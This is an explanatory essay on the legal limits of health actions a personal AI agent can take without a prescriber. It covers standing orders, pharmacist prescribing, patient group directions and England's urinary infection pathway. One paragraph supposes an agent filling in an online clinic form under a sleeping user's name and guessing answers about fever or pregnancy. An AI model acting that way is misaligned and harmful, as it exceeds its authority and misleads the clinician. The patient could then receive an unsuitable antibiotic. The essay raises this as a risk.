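# What health actions a personal AI agent may take without clinician sign-off

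## Health actions, prescriptions and personal AI agents

A personal AI agent is software that acts for a consumer rather than a clinic, and can take actions such as booking, buying or ordering as well as give information. In health care, the law reserves some of these actions for prescribers, the professionals it allows to authorise prescription medicines. What an agent may do without a prescriber depends on the action, the place and the date. Tanner (2026) reports in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that US state legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and that 33 had become law across 22 states by the end of July.

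Suppose a woman in Ohio texts her sister before bed that it burns when she pees, that this is the second time since summer, and that she can't face the clinic again. At two in the morning, while she is asleep, her agent reads the text, which it has permission to do. It also reads data from her watch, which show a resting heart rate nine beats per minute above normal and a slightly raised wrist temperature. It infers that she has a urinary tract infection. The agent has her card details, her address, and a list of her past medicines that includes the antibiotic she took last time.

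At minimum, the agent could leave a note for the morning explaining what these symptoms usually mean and that fever, back pain or vomiting would be a reason to see someone the same day. It could book an appointment, though perhaps not a soon one. *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which patients in US cities waited an average of 23.5 days for a nonurgent physical with a family doctor, 16 percent longer than in 2009. A sick patient can usually get in sooner, but the figure helps explain why people look for another way. The agent could also buy a painkiller or a home urine test for delivery by breakfast, order a laboratory test, or request a refill if she is running low on a regular medicine for something else. It could also try to start the antibiotic.

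That list runs only roughly from safe to dangerous. Ibuprofen for someone with kidney disease can do more harm than another three months of a thyroid tablet she has taken for ten years, and a reassuring explanation can keep someone at home who should be in hospital. The legal differences are clearer. Anyone may explain a symptom or buy ibuprofen, but the antibiotic needs a prescriber. States differ on which laboratory tests people can order for themselves.

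### What a prescription is for

US federal law restricts a drug to prescription when people cannot use it safely without a licensed practitioner's supervision. Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the reason may be the drug's toxicity or other potential for harm, the way the patient has to take it, or the other measures that its use requires. The last reason covers fairly mild drugs that make sense only after a diagnosis or alongside blood tests. England sorts its medicines into those that ordinary shops may sell, those that need a pharmacist's supervision, and those that need a prescription. The US has no general equivalent of the pharmacist-supervised group.

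The Ohio woman's antibiotic is a fair example. It is cheap, and she tolerated it last time. But her raised temperature could mean that the infection has reached her kidneys, where some of the usual tablets for a bladder infection work poorly. The burning could come from a sexually transmitted infection, which needs a different drug. She might be pregnant. And if she has no bacterial infection at all, the tablets expose her to side effects without helping her, and they help resistant bacteria to spread, which harms other people too. The prescriber mostly judges whether this drug suits this patient today, and her text messages contain little of the information needed to decide that.

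In the US, who may make that judgement depends on state law. Doctors may, and dentists may within their field. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants may too, although some states require them to work with a supervising or collaborating doctor. In England, doctors and dentists may make it, and so may nurses, pharmacists and members of several other professions if they have taken a further qualification. All of these are people who hold a registration or licence that can be taken away.

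Sign-off here means a prescriber's approval of one action for one patient before it takes effect, however much work went into the approval. A doctor who examines the patient for twenty minutes signs off, and so does one who spends thirty seconds on an online form. A doctor who checks the agent's decision the following week does not, because the patient has already taken the tablets.

A refill is a further supply of a medicine under an existing prescription. If a prescriber writes for thirty tablets with five refills, the pharmacy can supply the drug six times on that one approval. A renewal is a new authorisation to continue the same medicine once the old prescription has run out. Tanner notes that a renewal generally takes a licensed prescriber; pharmacists typically cannot grant one. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, an industry body, told her this is because a patient's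 blood results may have changed enough since the last prescription that a provider ought to adjust the drug or stop it, though he regards renewals as a fairly low-risk use of AI.

Everyday usage blurs "refill" and "renewal". The Associated Press, in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), called Utah's trial of the chatbot Doctronic a "refill program", although Doctronic handles renewals. According to Tanner, a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request on 4 November 2026. The distinction matters for an agent because software that triggers a refill uses an approval a human has already given, while software that granted a renewal would be giving the approval itself.

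Patients can sometimes lawfully receive a prescription medicine without a clinician signing off on their individual case. Under a standing order, which a prescriber approves in advance, staff can treat any patient who meets its written criteria without a new order. Nurses who give flu vaccinations usually work under one, within conditions set by state law. Because a standing order puts much of the prescriber's judgement into written criteria, software can check at any hour whether a patient meets them, provided it has the necessary facts.

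### What consumer products could do in late 2026

A product informs when it changes only what its user knows, and acts when it changes something outside the conversation, such as by booking an appointment, spending money or adding a request to a clinician's queue. By this test, most consumer health products from the large technology companies inform, since they read a lot of information but take few actions.

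More than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). On 23 July 2026 the company began letting adults in the US connect ChatGPT to Apple Health, which stores readings from watches and other apps on the iPhone, and to medical records from US hospital systems, the clinic chain One Medical and the testing company Function Health. An earlier version had a separate area for health, but more than 70 percent of health conversations among people with access took place outside it. With permission, ChatGPT can now use the data in any conversation, for instance when someone with a food allergy asks for a restaurant.

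One ChatGPT feature comes close to the first half of the Ohio case. According to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can give unprompted updates when new medical records arrive or when it detects a new trend in the user's Apple Health data. These updates only provide information. ChatGPT cannot edit a provider's records or write to Apple Health, and if a user mentions that she has stopped a drug, it updates only her profile inside ChatGPT. OpenAI does not intend the feature for diagnosis or treatment. ChatGPT can act indirectly, through plugins that link it to other services. OpenAI gives the example of sending a running partner a training plan based on the user's Apple Health data, and says ChatGPT may ask for confirmation before some sensitive actions.

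ChatGPT's default permissions for health data loosened within a couple of months. At the July launch, ChatGPT asked before using connected health data unless the user had told it to stop asking. By September, new health connections followed the user's general setting for plugins, which defaults to "Allow low-risk actions". Users can instead choose the stricter "Always ask" or "Allow read actions", or the looser "Allow all actions", which carries a warning of elevated risk. OpenAI's help page gives no examples of low-risk health actions, so users who keep the default are relying on the company to decide which actions qualify.

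Microsoft's Copilot Health, which opened a waitlist on 12 March 2026, draws on even more sources. *Introducing Copilot Health* (Gross, Hames and colleagues, 2026) lists more than 50 kinds of wearable device, records from over 50,000 US hospitals and provider organisations, and laboratory results from Function. The product also searches live directories for clinicians by specialty, location, language and insurance. The announced features go no further than finding a clinician, and Microsoft, too, says its product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. *Microsoft launches Copilot Health* (The Next Web, 2026) describes a phased release to English-speaking adults in the US and notes that Anthropic had unveiled Claude for Healthcare in January.

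Google has also expanded from fitness tracking into medical records. On 7 May 2026, it renamed the Fitbit app Google Health and took its AI coach out of public preview, with analysis of medical records for paying subscribers, as Android Authority reported in *Google Health Coach is officially here to replace generic fitness advice* (2026). The app combines data from wearables, medical records, Apple Health and Health Connect, Android's equivalent of Apple Health. Google also promised that users would soon be able to share their data with doctors. *A new era for your wellness*, by Google, describes a coach that suggests workouts, comments on sleep and summarises records, but none of these functions would get a user a medical appointment.

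Several of these services draw on Apple's watch and data store. In September 2026, Apple (2026) announced watches that measure heart rate variability (small changes in the interval between beats) more often than before, along with a daily readiness score and a redesigned Health app. The event also brought Apple closer to supporting health actions. Quest Diagnostics (2026), a laboratory company, described an upcoming update that would put its tests inside the Health app. Chain Drug Review reported that a panel of more than 50 biomarkers would cost $119. Users would still choose, schedule and pay for the panel themselves in the app, then go to one of about 2,000 Quest sites for the test. The panel is preventive and measures heart health, metabolic health and organ function, so it would be poorly suited to detecting a bladder infection.

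Apple has been more cautious with chatbots. In mid-November it opened a study of how people use a health chatbot that it built with OpenEvidence, whose AI tool many clinicians already use. The study is open to up to 200,000 US adults aged 21 and over, who may share their resting heart rate, sleep, activity or laboratory results. The app answers with links to the medical literature. Apple says it should detect certain worrying questions and suggest that the person follow up with a provider, but the app takes no further action.

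Researchers have reason to study people's conversations with health chatbots as well as the chatbots' answers. ABC News' *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study* (2026) cites Oxford work, published in February 2026, in which chatbots identified the condition nearly 95 percent of the time when researchers tested them on written cases, while ordinary users reached the right answer less than 35 percent of the time. The chatbots in that experiment date from 2024 and newer ones are much stronger, so the first figure is a poor guide to current systems. The gap between the figures is more important, because much of the accuracy was lost in the exchange between the chatbot and the user, who may leave out a symptom or misread the advice. An agent that gathers its own evidence from messages and a watch avoids some of that loss, but it can miss symptoms that only the user can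 report, such as back pain.

Amazon's Health AI is the clearest case of a consumer health product that takes actions for its users. It first appeared in the app of One Medical, which Amazon bought in 2023, and in 2026 Amazon began extending it to customers of its shopping site and app. If users consent, it reads their medical history, medications, laboratory results and clinical notes through the network that US providers use to exchange records. It can also see relevant Amazon purchases, such as vitamins or a blood pressure monitor. The early version helped people book One Medical appointments and renew medications. Health AI can recommend products from Amazon's store when customers ask, and can connect them with a clinician by message, by video or in person.

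Health AI can request a prescription renewal, but it can't prescribe. It sends the request to a One Medical provider, and the customer then chooses which pharmacy fills it. New prescriptions also come from a clinician. Amazon's introductory offer gives eligible Prime members up to five free message consultations for more than 30 common conditions, including urinary tract infections. Other customers can use Amazon's pay-per-visit service, which charges $29 for a visit by message. If the Ohio woman typed her symptoms into Health AI in the morning, she might have her antibiotic by the end of the day, and the chatbot, clinic, pharmacy and shop would all belong to one company. The clinician's decision would be the only step Amazon has not automated. Amazon says that Health AI is not meant for diagnosis or treatment without a care provider's support, and that it directs customers to a human when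 it is unsure of a clinical recommendation.

Amazon has the advantage of employing people to whom its software can pass requests. OpenAI has no clinic attached to ChatGPT, and it says the consumer health feature is not for use by providers or insurers.

Some health agents work for institutions rather than patients. Amazon Connect Health answers the phone for clinics and hospitals. From November 2026 it could handle a whole incoming call by itself, letting a patient book a visit, request a refill and ask about parking in one conversation. Kayser reports that it gives no clinical advice and transfers urgent calls to staff. Landi (2026) reports in *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents* that the pharmacy chain CVS Health and the insurer Cigna are testing OpenAI agents on referrals and on prior authorisations, the approvals that insurers require before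 they will pay for a treatment. An institution can restrict what these agents access and check their work, whereas a personal agent answers to its user and may act when nobody is checking.

Computer-use agents operate ordinary software through the screen, as a person does, so the technique is not limited to hospitals. A consumer's agent with the same ability could open an online clinic's website, fill in the questionnaire under the woman's name and pay the fee. If the form asked about fever, back pain or pregnancy, the agent would have to guess or wake her. If it guessed, the clinician might still approve the antibiotic as usual, relying on answers the patient never gave.

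## How nurses and pharmacists act without a new prescription

If a US hospital has a standing order for low potassium, a nurse who sees from the morning blood tests that a patient's potassium has dropped can start replacing it before any doctor has read the result. Such an order would give the potassium level at which the nurse may act, the dose, which patients to exclude (people with failing kidneys, for instance) and when to repeat the test.

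The legal conditions on that arrangement apply mostly to the hospital rather than the nurse. A consumer's AI agent has no hospital to meet those conditions, so the purpose of each one matters.

### The federal rule for hospitals

The main rule is section 482.24(c)(3) in Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It is part of the conditions of participation, the standards that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) sets for hospitals that take part in Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older, disabled and poorer Americans. These standards protect every patient in a participating hospital, whoever pays the bill. The July 2021 text, from eCFR's *Condition of participation* (2021), allows a hospital to use standing orders, order sets and protocols only if it meets four conditions.

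The hospital's medical staff and its nursing and pharmacy leaders must all review and approve each order. Each group is likely to catch different mistakes. A pharmacist may notice a drug interaction that the doctors missed, and a senior nurse may know that the wards can't reliably take a measurement the order depends on.

The hospital must also show that the order is consistent with nationally recognised, evidence-based guidelines. It must be able to give an inspector the evidence behind the order, but it does not have to copy a national template.

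The same leaders must keep reviewing the order for usefulness and safety. The regulation sets no interval, but CMS accepts a yearly review if the hospital also has a way to update the order when guidelines change between reviews. Reviewers are supposed to check whether patients suffered preventable harm and whether staff followed the order as written. If staff often departed from it, the hospital has to work out whether the order or the training was the cause.

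The remaining condition is that the practitioner who gave the order, or another who is responsible for the patient's care, must promptly date, time and authenticate it in the patient's record. Authenticating an entry means confirming it under one's own name. The practitioner can cancel the order or decline to authenticate it if the treatment wasn't medically necessary, and the record must show that. The patient may already have had the drug by then, so authentication is not sign-off. It can still stop a second dose, and it means a named clinician has looked at what happened to this patient.

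In guidance attached to *"Standing Orders" in Hospitals* (2008), CMS ruled out systems in which a doctor authenticates an entry that he or she cannot review. It also refused to accept a doctor's failure to object within a set time as authentication. A company that sent a clinician a nightly list of treatments started by software, and took no reply as approval, would not meet this standard.

Hospitals use the terms "protocol", "order set" and "standing order" loosely, so CMS looks at what the document allows staff to do. The four conditions apply if a nurse may start treatment from it before a doctor has ordered anything for the patient, but not if it is only a menu from which a doctor builds an order for one patient. If such a menu includes a potassium protocol that nurses may start on their own, the hospital must put that protocol through the full review.

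Hospitals may not use even a properly approved standing order to restrain or seclude a patient, or to push staff into clinical decisions outside their scope of practice (the tasks their licence covers). The American Medical Association's *Are standing orders for routine care prohibited?* (2026) gives essentially the same conditions as the 2021 text, and adds that Medicare may refuse to pay if no physician evaluated the patient or if the record does not show why that patient needed the service. In March 2026, CMS's *Technical Corrections to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026) revised much of the agency's hospital guidance but left the part on standing orders unchanged.

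### How the rule took shape

Vaccines were the first case in which the federal government relaxed its requirement for a doctor's order. Until October 2002, its conditions for hospitals, nursing homes and home health agencies required a physician's order even for a flu vaccination. CMS dropped the requirement for influenza and pneumococcal vaccines, citing low vaccination rates (Federal Register, 2002). By its 1999 figures, only 45 percent of people aged 65 or older had received a flu vaccination and 35 percent a pneumococcal one, although Medicare paid for both. Before an outbreak at a Texas nursing home in January 1997, staff had given the pneumococcal vaccine to ten of the 90 residents. Two of the three residents with confirmed infections died.

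The CMS exception lets staff vaccinate under a physician-approved policy, but they must first assess the patient for contraindications, the reasons not to give a particular medicine to a particular person. CDC described such programmes as letting nurses and pharmacists vaccinate, where state law allows, without a physician's examination or direct order. Vaccines are among the easiest treatments to give this way because the patient needs no diagnosis, nearly everyone in the target group should be vaccinated, and the usual side effect is a sore arm. The exception remains in the hospital rule on nursing services, which also appears in eCFR's *Condition of participation* (2021). For other drugs, that rule allows standing orders only if they meet the four conditions above.

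The rules for those other drugs were much less settled in 2008. On 8 February, CMS told hospital inspectors in a note that staff could not start a standing order for a drug, even one the medical staff had approved, unless a practitioner responsible for the patient ordered it. Read literally, the note defeated the purpose of a standing order, because the nurse would still have to get a doctor's permission before using it.

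Emergency nurses objected. *ED nursing standing orders for meds in jeopardy?* (2008) reported that the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, was reading its own medication standard in much the same way. Denise King, then president of the Emergency Nurses Association, gave the example of a rapid response team, which may have no physician and may need to give concentrated sugar to a diabetic patient with severely low blood glucose. She also pointed out that hospitals relied on nurses' protocols to meet required targets for how soon patients with suspected heart attacks get aspirin.

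CMS withdrew the note on 24 October 2008. Nurses had worried about losing standing orders for painkillers, feverish children and heart attacks, according to *CMS says yes, ED nurses can use standing orders* (2009). In its memo, CMS wrote that a practitioner still had to sign the order, but that the timing of the paperwork "should not be a barrier to effective emergency response". Staff should enter the order in the record as soon as possible after acting on it, as they would with a spoken order. CMS also warned that patients could come to harm if hospitals routinely expected nurses to make decisions outside their scope of practice.

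The four conditions come from CMS's 2012 rule, *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Reform of Hospital and Critical Access Hospital Conditions*. The agency estimated that the standing-order change would save hospitals $90 million a year. It declined to define "standing order" because it had found no definition that hospitals shared. One commenter feared that staff who acted in good faith without a physician's order could be held liable. CMS replied that liability was outside the scope of the rule, and that hospitals worried about it did not have to use standing orders.

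In the same reply, CMS wrote that "there must be an initiating order" from an authorised practitioner before staff use a standing order for a particular patient. This looks much like the note it had withdrawn four years earlier. The regulation contains no such requirement, and since 2013 CMS has told inspectors that the rule covers treatment a nurse starts without a prior order for that patient. The later reading fits the text better, and inspectors apply it. Still, CMS took both positions within a few years, even for nurses who work near a doctor.

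### What a standing order must contain

The federal rule governs how a hospital adopts an order, and state law determines what a nurse may do under it. State health departments and nursing boards give the most detailed advice on what to write down.

Little (2022), in *Standing Orders for Nursing Practice in the Local Health Department Clinical Setting*, sets out North Carolina's requirements for local health departments. An order there must have these parts:

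1. the condition or situation that it covers
2. the criteria for assessing the patient
3. subjective findings, meaning what the patient reports
4. objective findings, such as a measurement or laboratory result
5. the plan of care, including treatment, nursing actions and follow-up
6. the circumstances in which the nurse must call a prescriber
7. the date on which someone wrote or last reviewed it
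8. a prescriber's signature

An order for chlamydia, a common sexually transmitted infection, might apply when a patient has a positive laboratory test. The nurse would ask about allergies, pregnancy and current medicines. If the answers met the order's criteria, she would supply a seven-day course of doxycycline, taken twice a day, explain how to take it, and arrange treatment for partners. Fever or pelvic pain could mean the infection has spread, so either would be a red flag, a symptom or fact that takes a patient out of the protocol and requires referral. Pregnancy would rule out doxycycline, but the order could presumably name another drug for pregnant patients, since the written criteria would still determine the choice.

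According to Little, no order may require a nurse to make a medical diagnosis or pick the best of several treatments. A nurse may decide whether a finding is normal, but she needs something objective, such as a laboratory result, to decide between possible explanations for an abnormal one. The Ohio woman's burning on urination is plainly abnormal, but whether a bladder infection or chlamydia is causing it is the kind of question that North Carolina leaves to a prescriber.

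Nurses in North Carolina may not use a standing order to treat a sore throat based on a rapid strep test, or flu based on a rapid flu test. They can run the test, but must then refer the patient to a medical provider. According to Little, this is because treatment depends on the test result, the symptoms and whether the patient needs more tests, and weighing these is a medical decision. A positive strep test does not distinguish someone who is ill with the bacterium from someone who carries it harmlessly and has a sore throat caused by a virus.

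Missouri separates assessment from treatment even for a finger-prick blood test. A nurse there can take the sample without a doctor's order, because the state's nursing board regards this as assessment. The physician decides what to do about the result, according to the Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services' *Physician Orders*, so the nurse needs a standing order, protocol or collaborative practice agreement before acting on it. A consumer's agent could do a good deal of assessment under this distinction, including reading data from a smartwatch, asking about symptoms and having a test kit sent to the house.

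Washington State's guidance gives nurses somewhat more discretion. The Nursing Care Quality Assurance Commission's *Standing Orders* (2021, revised November 2023), which is not legally binding, describes standing orders as tools that guide diagnosis as well as assessment and treatment. State nursing law neither permits nor prohibits them. The commission still expects nurses to follow an order as written and to consult an authorised practitioner before deviating from it. It also expects the record to show when a nurse decided not to follow the order at all, so a nurse may decline to act even when the patient meets every criterion.

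Washington's commission wants the order to specify who may use it, with what training, under what supervision and in which settings. The institution should maintain a written record of authorised staff and keep checking that they are competent. The order should list medicines by generic name, with exact doses and routes, and be reviewed at least once a year.

When a pharmacy supplies the medicine, the pharmacist needs to know who authorized the request. In North Carolina, a prescription that a nurse writes for the health department's own or contracted pharmacy should carry the prescriber's name, the nurse's name and the words "per standing order". The prescriber in these cases seems to be the provider who signed the standing order, though this is not clear. The nurse may telephone other pharmacies in some circumstances, but may not send an electronic prescription. Nurses who hand out medicines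 themselves must be registered nurses with specific state training, and they may supply only drugs on a formulary, a closed list set by regulation.

### Pharmacists' authority

US pharmacists can start or continue a prescription medicine without a new prescription in several ways, which differ in how much they depend on another professional.

Under a collaborative practice agreement, a prescriber delegates defined treatment decisions to a pharmacist. A typical agreement might let the pharmacist adjust the dose of a blood thinner after each blood test. The prescriber has usually made the diagnosis, and the agreement specifies which drugs the pharmacist may change and when to refer the patient back. States differ on whether an agreement can cover patients the prescriber has not referred. Idaho first required a referral for each patient, then allowed agreements that cover a whole population.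 These agreements don't help patients in towns where the pharmacist can't find a willing prescriber.

Under a statewide protocol, any pharmacist who meets the state's conditions may supply a specified medicine. Washington has used a similar instrument, a statewide standing order, for naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses. Naloxone suits a standing order because a person who has stopped breathing cannot wait for a consultation, and the drug does little to someone who has taken no opioids. The state writes and maintains the document, and pharmacists across the state follow the same text.

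Some states let pharmacists prescribe on their own authority, which can exist alongside standing orders and collaborative practice agreements. Therapeutic Research Center's *Test and Treat* lists all three in Alaska. Pharmacists there can independently treat minor, self-limiting conditions that a simple approved test can diagnose. They can also treat whatever falls under a statewide standing order from the health department's chief medical officer. But they need a collaborative practice agreement to start or change other drug therapy.

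Emergency refill laws let pharmacists supply patients who have run out of a medicine until they can reach a prescriber. The prescription often has no refills left, so the pharmacist is in effect granting a short renewal. Ohio passed its law in 2015, after Kevin Houdeshell, a man with type 1 diabetes, died when he could not get more insulin over the New Year holiday. In Idaho, according to a 2018 presentation by the Idaho Board of Pharmacy, a pharmacist could give an emergency refill once in six months, for no more than 30 days, and not for controlled drugs (opioids and other medicines under extra legal restrictions because people misuse them). These laws rely on an earlier decision that the drug was right for the patient, and on the likelihood that a gap in treatment would do more harm than one more supply.

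### Idaho's criteria

Idaho has gone further than most states, and its statute was unusually open about which conditions a pharmacist can handle. It began in 2011 with vaccines for people aged 12 and over and with fluoride supplements, for which pharmacists had previously needed a collaborative practice agreement. Later it stated general criteria. By the text in Justia's *2021 Idaho Code* (2021), pharmacists could prescribe for conditions that met any one of these:

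- the condition does not require a new diagnosis
- it is minor and generally self-limiting
- a test guides the diagnosis or clinical decision, and federal law classes that test as simple enough to waive most laboratory requirements
- the pharmacist judges that the patient's health or safety is at risk without an immediate supply, in which case the pharmacist may give only enough to last until another provider sees the patient

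The criteria justify acting without a doctor for different reasons. If the patient needs no new diagnosis, someone else has already made the diagnosis. If the condition is minor, a mistake should do little harm, because most patients get better anyway. A test provides part of the diagnosis, and in an emergency waiting for a doctor is more dangerous than acting without one.

Two of these reasons are weaker than they look. The pharmacist must still tell a cold sore from something worse before treating the condition as minor. The federal waiver means that a test is easy to perform with little risk of a wrong reading, not that its result decides the treatment. Rapid strep tests qualify for the waiver, so an Idaho pharmacist could prescribe based on the same test that a North Carolina nurse may not use as the basis for treatment.

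Idaho placed safeguards on pharmacists' freedom to prescribe. The 2021 statute barred the pharmacy board from letting them prescribe controlled drugs. *Pharmacist Prescriptive Authority*, an article on the state's experience, describes duties to keep records and to notify the patient's primary care provider within five business days. That notice comes too late to prevent the first dose, but the provider, who manages the patient's other medicines, learns about the new one.

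Idaho reorganised its pharmacy law in 2025, when House Bill 200 moved the board's rules into statute, according to the Idaho Board of Pharmacy. In Justia's *Chapter 17* (2025), the section that held the four criteria in 2021 is titled "Definitions", so the list above should be read as the 2021 law. Counsel Stack's *Pharmacist Prescribing* (2026) reproduces a section added in 2025 that sets out the pharmacist's duties. Pharmacists may prescribe independently only for conditions in which they have the education and have kept up their competence. They must obtain adequate information about the patient's health, keep records that justify the care, and recognise when a case is beyond their knowledge and refer the patient.

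This change of approach matters for software because a company could test whether its agent had stayed within a list of conditions, but would find it harder to show that the agent recognised the limits of its knowledge. In any case, the section gives this authority to pharmacists. The Idaho Legislature's *Practice of Pharmacy* lets pharmacists decide for themselves whether an act falls within their practice. They first consider whether any law expressly prohibits it and whether it matches their education, training and experience. They use the same test to decide whether they may delegate the act to someone they supervise.

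### Patient group directions in England

England's nearest equivalent to a standing order is the patient group direction, a written instruction under which named types of registered professional may supply or administer a medicine to a defined group of patients. The Human Medicines Regulations 2012 exempt medicines given this way from the usual rule that a prescription medicine needs a prescriber. A nurse in a travel clinic may use a patient group direction to give a vaccine, and a pharmacist may use one to supply an antibiotic for a bladder infection under the NHS's Pharmacy First service.

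A pharmacist and either a doctor or a dentist must sign the direction, and then the responsible organisation, such as an NHS trust, must authorise it. The required contents resemble North Carolina's, with more detail about the drug. The direction must state when it takes effect and expires, which clinical situations it covers, who qualifies and who does not, and when to seek a doctor's advice. It must also give the medicine's form, strength, maximum dose, route and frequency, along with any warnings, follow-up and record-keeping. NICE, which issues clinical guidance for the NHS, recommends that a direction last no more than three years. The organisation should involve an infection specialist when it draws up a direction for antibiotics.

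The regulations list the professions that may use a direction, including nurses, midwives, pharmacists, paramedics, physiotherapists, optometrists and, since June 2024, pharmacy technicians. The organisation must also designate each individual in writing. Healthcare assistants and students do not qualify, however well trained for the task.

A professional who qualifies to use a group direction also can't pass the task to someone who doesn't. The nurse who decides that a patient fits the direction must supply or give the medicine herself, because she is the only person who has considered that patient individually. If a clinic wants a healthcare assistant to give flu injections, a prescriber has to assess the patients and write an instruction that names them, which English practice calls a patient-specific direction. The assistant can then give the injections because a prescriber has considered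 each patient.

The government has previously allowed different people to carry out these steps. During the Covid-19 pandemic, it changed the law so that ministers could approve national protocols for Covid-19 and flu vaccines. Under these protocols, a registered professional assessed each person and trained staff with no registration gave the injection. An agent that used a patient group direction would need an exception for the assessment instead, since it would assess the patient, who would then take the tablets themselves.

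### Questions common to these rules

These regimes differ in form, but much the same questions decide what each one allows.

One factor is whether someone has already made the diagnosis or written criteria can establish it. Emergency refills depend on an earlier diagnosis, and vaccines need none. New illnesses are harder. Suppose the Ohio woman took her symptoms to a nurse in North Carolina, a pharmacist in Idaho and a pharmacist in England. The nurse could take a urine sample under a standing order but would then probably have to refer her. Under Idaho's 2021 criteria, the pharmacist could have cited the urine dipstick, which is also a waived test, and used his own judgement about the rest. The English pharmacist could treat her if she met the direction's criteria exactly. For the same illness, the rules differ on who should handle the doubt that remains after the questions and the test,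 which Idaho leaves to the pharmacist but North Carolina does not leave to a nurse.

The rules also depend on how dangerous the medicine is and where it is taken. The Nursing Care Quality Assurance Commission notes that Washington law bars anyone from dispensing Schedule II drugs, the most tightly controlled that doctors can prescribe, under a standing order. A nurse may still give a patient controlled drugs directly under one. English nurses and pharmacists can give morphine under a patient group direction when a sick or injured person needs it immediately. Idaho's 2021 law did not let pharmacists prescribe any controlled drugs independently. Washington's distinction makes sense if much of the danger comes after the first dose, because a nurse at the bedside can respond if the patient's breathing slows, but a person taking tablets at home has no nurse there to help. A consumer's agent would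 nearly always be dealing with someone at home, even if it could read their pulse from a watch.

The regimes differ most in how much judgement they leave to the person acting. North Carolina tries to leave almost no medical judgement, while Idaho's newer section consists largely of duties to exercise judgement well. But even the strict regimes rely on that person to judge when to stop. CMS requires that a standing order be medically appropriate for the patient who gets it, and in Washington a nurse can decline to follow one, perhaps because the patient looks far sicker than the readings suggest. The exclusion criteria don't cover that patient, so software that only checks the criteria would go ahead.

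These arrangements also differ in who is responsible for the result. In North Carolina, the provider who signed the standing order is the prescriber, and the nurse is responsible for carrying it out properly. In Idaho, a pharmacist who prescribes independently is the prescriber. In England, the signatories and the organisation are responsible for the direction, and the professional is responsible for deciding that the patient fits it. CMS declined to discuss liability in 2012, but its rule still requires a practitioner's name in the patient's record. None of these arrangements lets whoever writes a protocol also be the only one who applies it and checks the outcome. A company that sold a prescribing agent directly to consumers could easily end up doing all three unless the law required it to involve someone else.

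## Deciding that a patient fits the rule

Applying a protocol requires collecting facts about the patient and comparing them with the written criteria. Software can make the comparison quickly and consistently. Collecting the facts is harder, because only the patient can feel many of the symptoms, and she may not know which ones matter.

England publishes the criteria for its Pharmacy First service as flowcharts, so anyone can follow them from a patient's complaint to a decision that the patient qualifies, doesn't qualify or needs a referral.

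### The urinary infection pathway

Pharmacy First, which began on 31 January 2024, pays pharmacists to assess and treat seven common conditions, mostly by supplying medicines under patient group directions. According to Community Pharmacy England's *Pharmacy First service* (2023), since 29 October 2026 approved pharmacists with a prescribing qualification can write a prescription within these pathways instead.

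The urinary pathway covers women aged 16 to 64 who do not have diabetes. It excludes women who are pregnant, who have a urinary catheter, or whose infections keep coming back, which means two episodes in six months or three in twelve. The current flowchart, reproduced in *Uncomplicated Urinary Tract Infection*, then takes the pharmacist through four checks:

1. Is she seriously ill? The pharmacist may calculate a NEWS2 score, which combines pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure and similar measurements, before sending her to an emergency department or calling an ambulance.
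2. Could the infection have reached her kidneys? Pain in the back under the ribs, a flu-like illness, shaking chills, a temperature of 37.9°C or above, nausea or vomiting each lead to a same-day referral.
3. Could something else explain the symptoms, or make them riskier? The pharmacist looks for vaginal discharge, irritation of the urethra, a sexually transmitted infection, pregnancy, changes due to menopause and a weakened immune system.
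4. How many of three key symptoms does she have? They are pain or burning when she passes urine, a new need to get up at night to do so, and cloudy urine.

A woman with two or three key symptoms probably has an infection. If her symptoms are mild, the pharmacist considers pain relief and self-care first. If they are moderate or severe, the pharmacist offers nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic, for three days. A woman with only one key symptom is about as likely to have another condition as an infection, so the pharmacist refers her. If she has none, the pharmacist refers her if she has other urinary symptoms and otherwise gives self-care advice. Anyone who is no better after 48 hours should come back.

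The red flags come before the symptom count, so a woman with all three symptoms and back pain does not get the antibiotic. Software that only added up evidence for a urinary infection would wrongly give it to her, because back pain makes an infection more likely but this treatment less suitable.

The symptom count is based on laboratory results from general practice. The UK Health Security Agency's *Diagnosis of urinary tract infections* (2025) reports that urine culture confirmed infection in 82 percent of women with all three symptoms, 74 percent of those with at least two, and 68 percent of those with at least one. These percentages and the size of each group imply that about half of the women with exactly one symptom had an infection, which fits the flowchart. GPs can use a urine dipstick to reduce the doubt about these women, whereas pharmacists refer them.

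So about a quarter of the women who pass the two-symptom test have no infection that a laboratory could confirm. The proportion could be higher in pharmacies, where people have vaguer complaints. Before Pharmacy First began, English pharmacists used a leaflet to check women under 65 with urinary symptoms. *Responding to Urinary Tract Infection Symptoms in England's Community Pharmacies* (2023) reports that 77 percent of these women fell into the group less likely to have an infection. In the general practice data, by contrast, 71 percent of women had at least two key symptoms.

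#### Exclusions and the patient's record

Before a woman can be given the antibiotic, she must also meet the criteria in the patient group direction for that drug. NHS England's *Supply of nitrofurantoin capsules/tablets for the treatment of Urinary Tract Infection* (2023), which applied until the end of September 2025, has more than thirty exclusions. Some concern the drug, such as poor kidney function, nerve damage in the hands or feet, and an inherited enzyme disorder called G6PD deficiency. Others are factors that make a resistant infection more likely, such as a recent stay in a foreign hospital or treatment for another urinary infection in the past three months. The direction also excludes anyone who has had a fever in the past 48 hours, even if her temperature is normal at the counter.

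Many of these exclusions apply only to a "known" condition. The pharmacist does not have to test for G6PD deficiency, but must act on it if the patient mentions it or it appears in her record. With the patient's consent, pharmacists must check her GP record during the consultation unless they have a good reason not to. An agent with access to her full history could do this check better than a busy pharmacist. It could find a kidney test from three years ago or an old message about a hospital stay in Spain, so there would be far less excuse for missing either.

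NHS England revised all the pathways on 1 October 2025, after what its *Community pharmacy advanced service specification* (2023) calls a clinical stocktake. Community Pharmacy Surrey and Sussex's *Pharmacy First Clinical Pathways changes October 2025* (2025) lists more emphasis on red flags and a new step for sending patients to emergency care. The top of the urinary flowchart now excludes women with diabetes. The older direction also excluded them, but so far down its list that a pharmacist could have finished most of the assessment before noticing.

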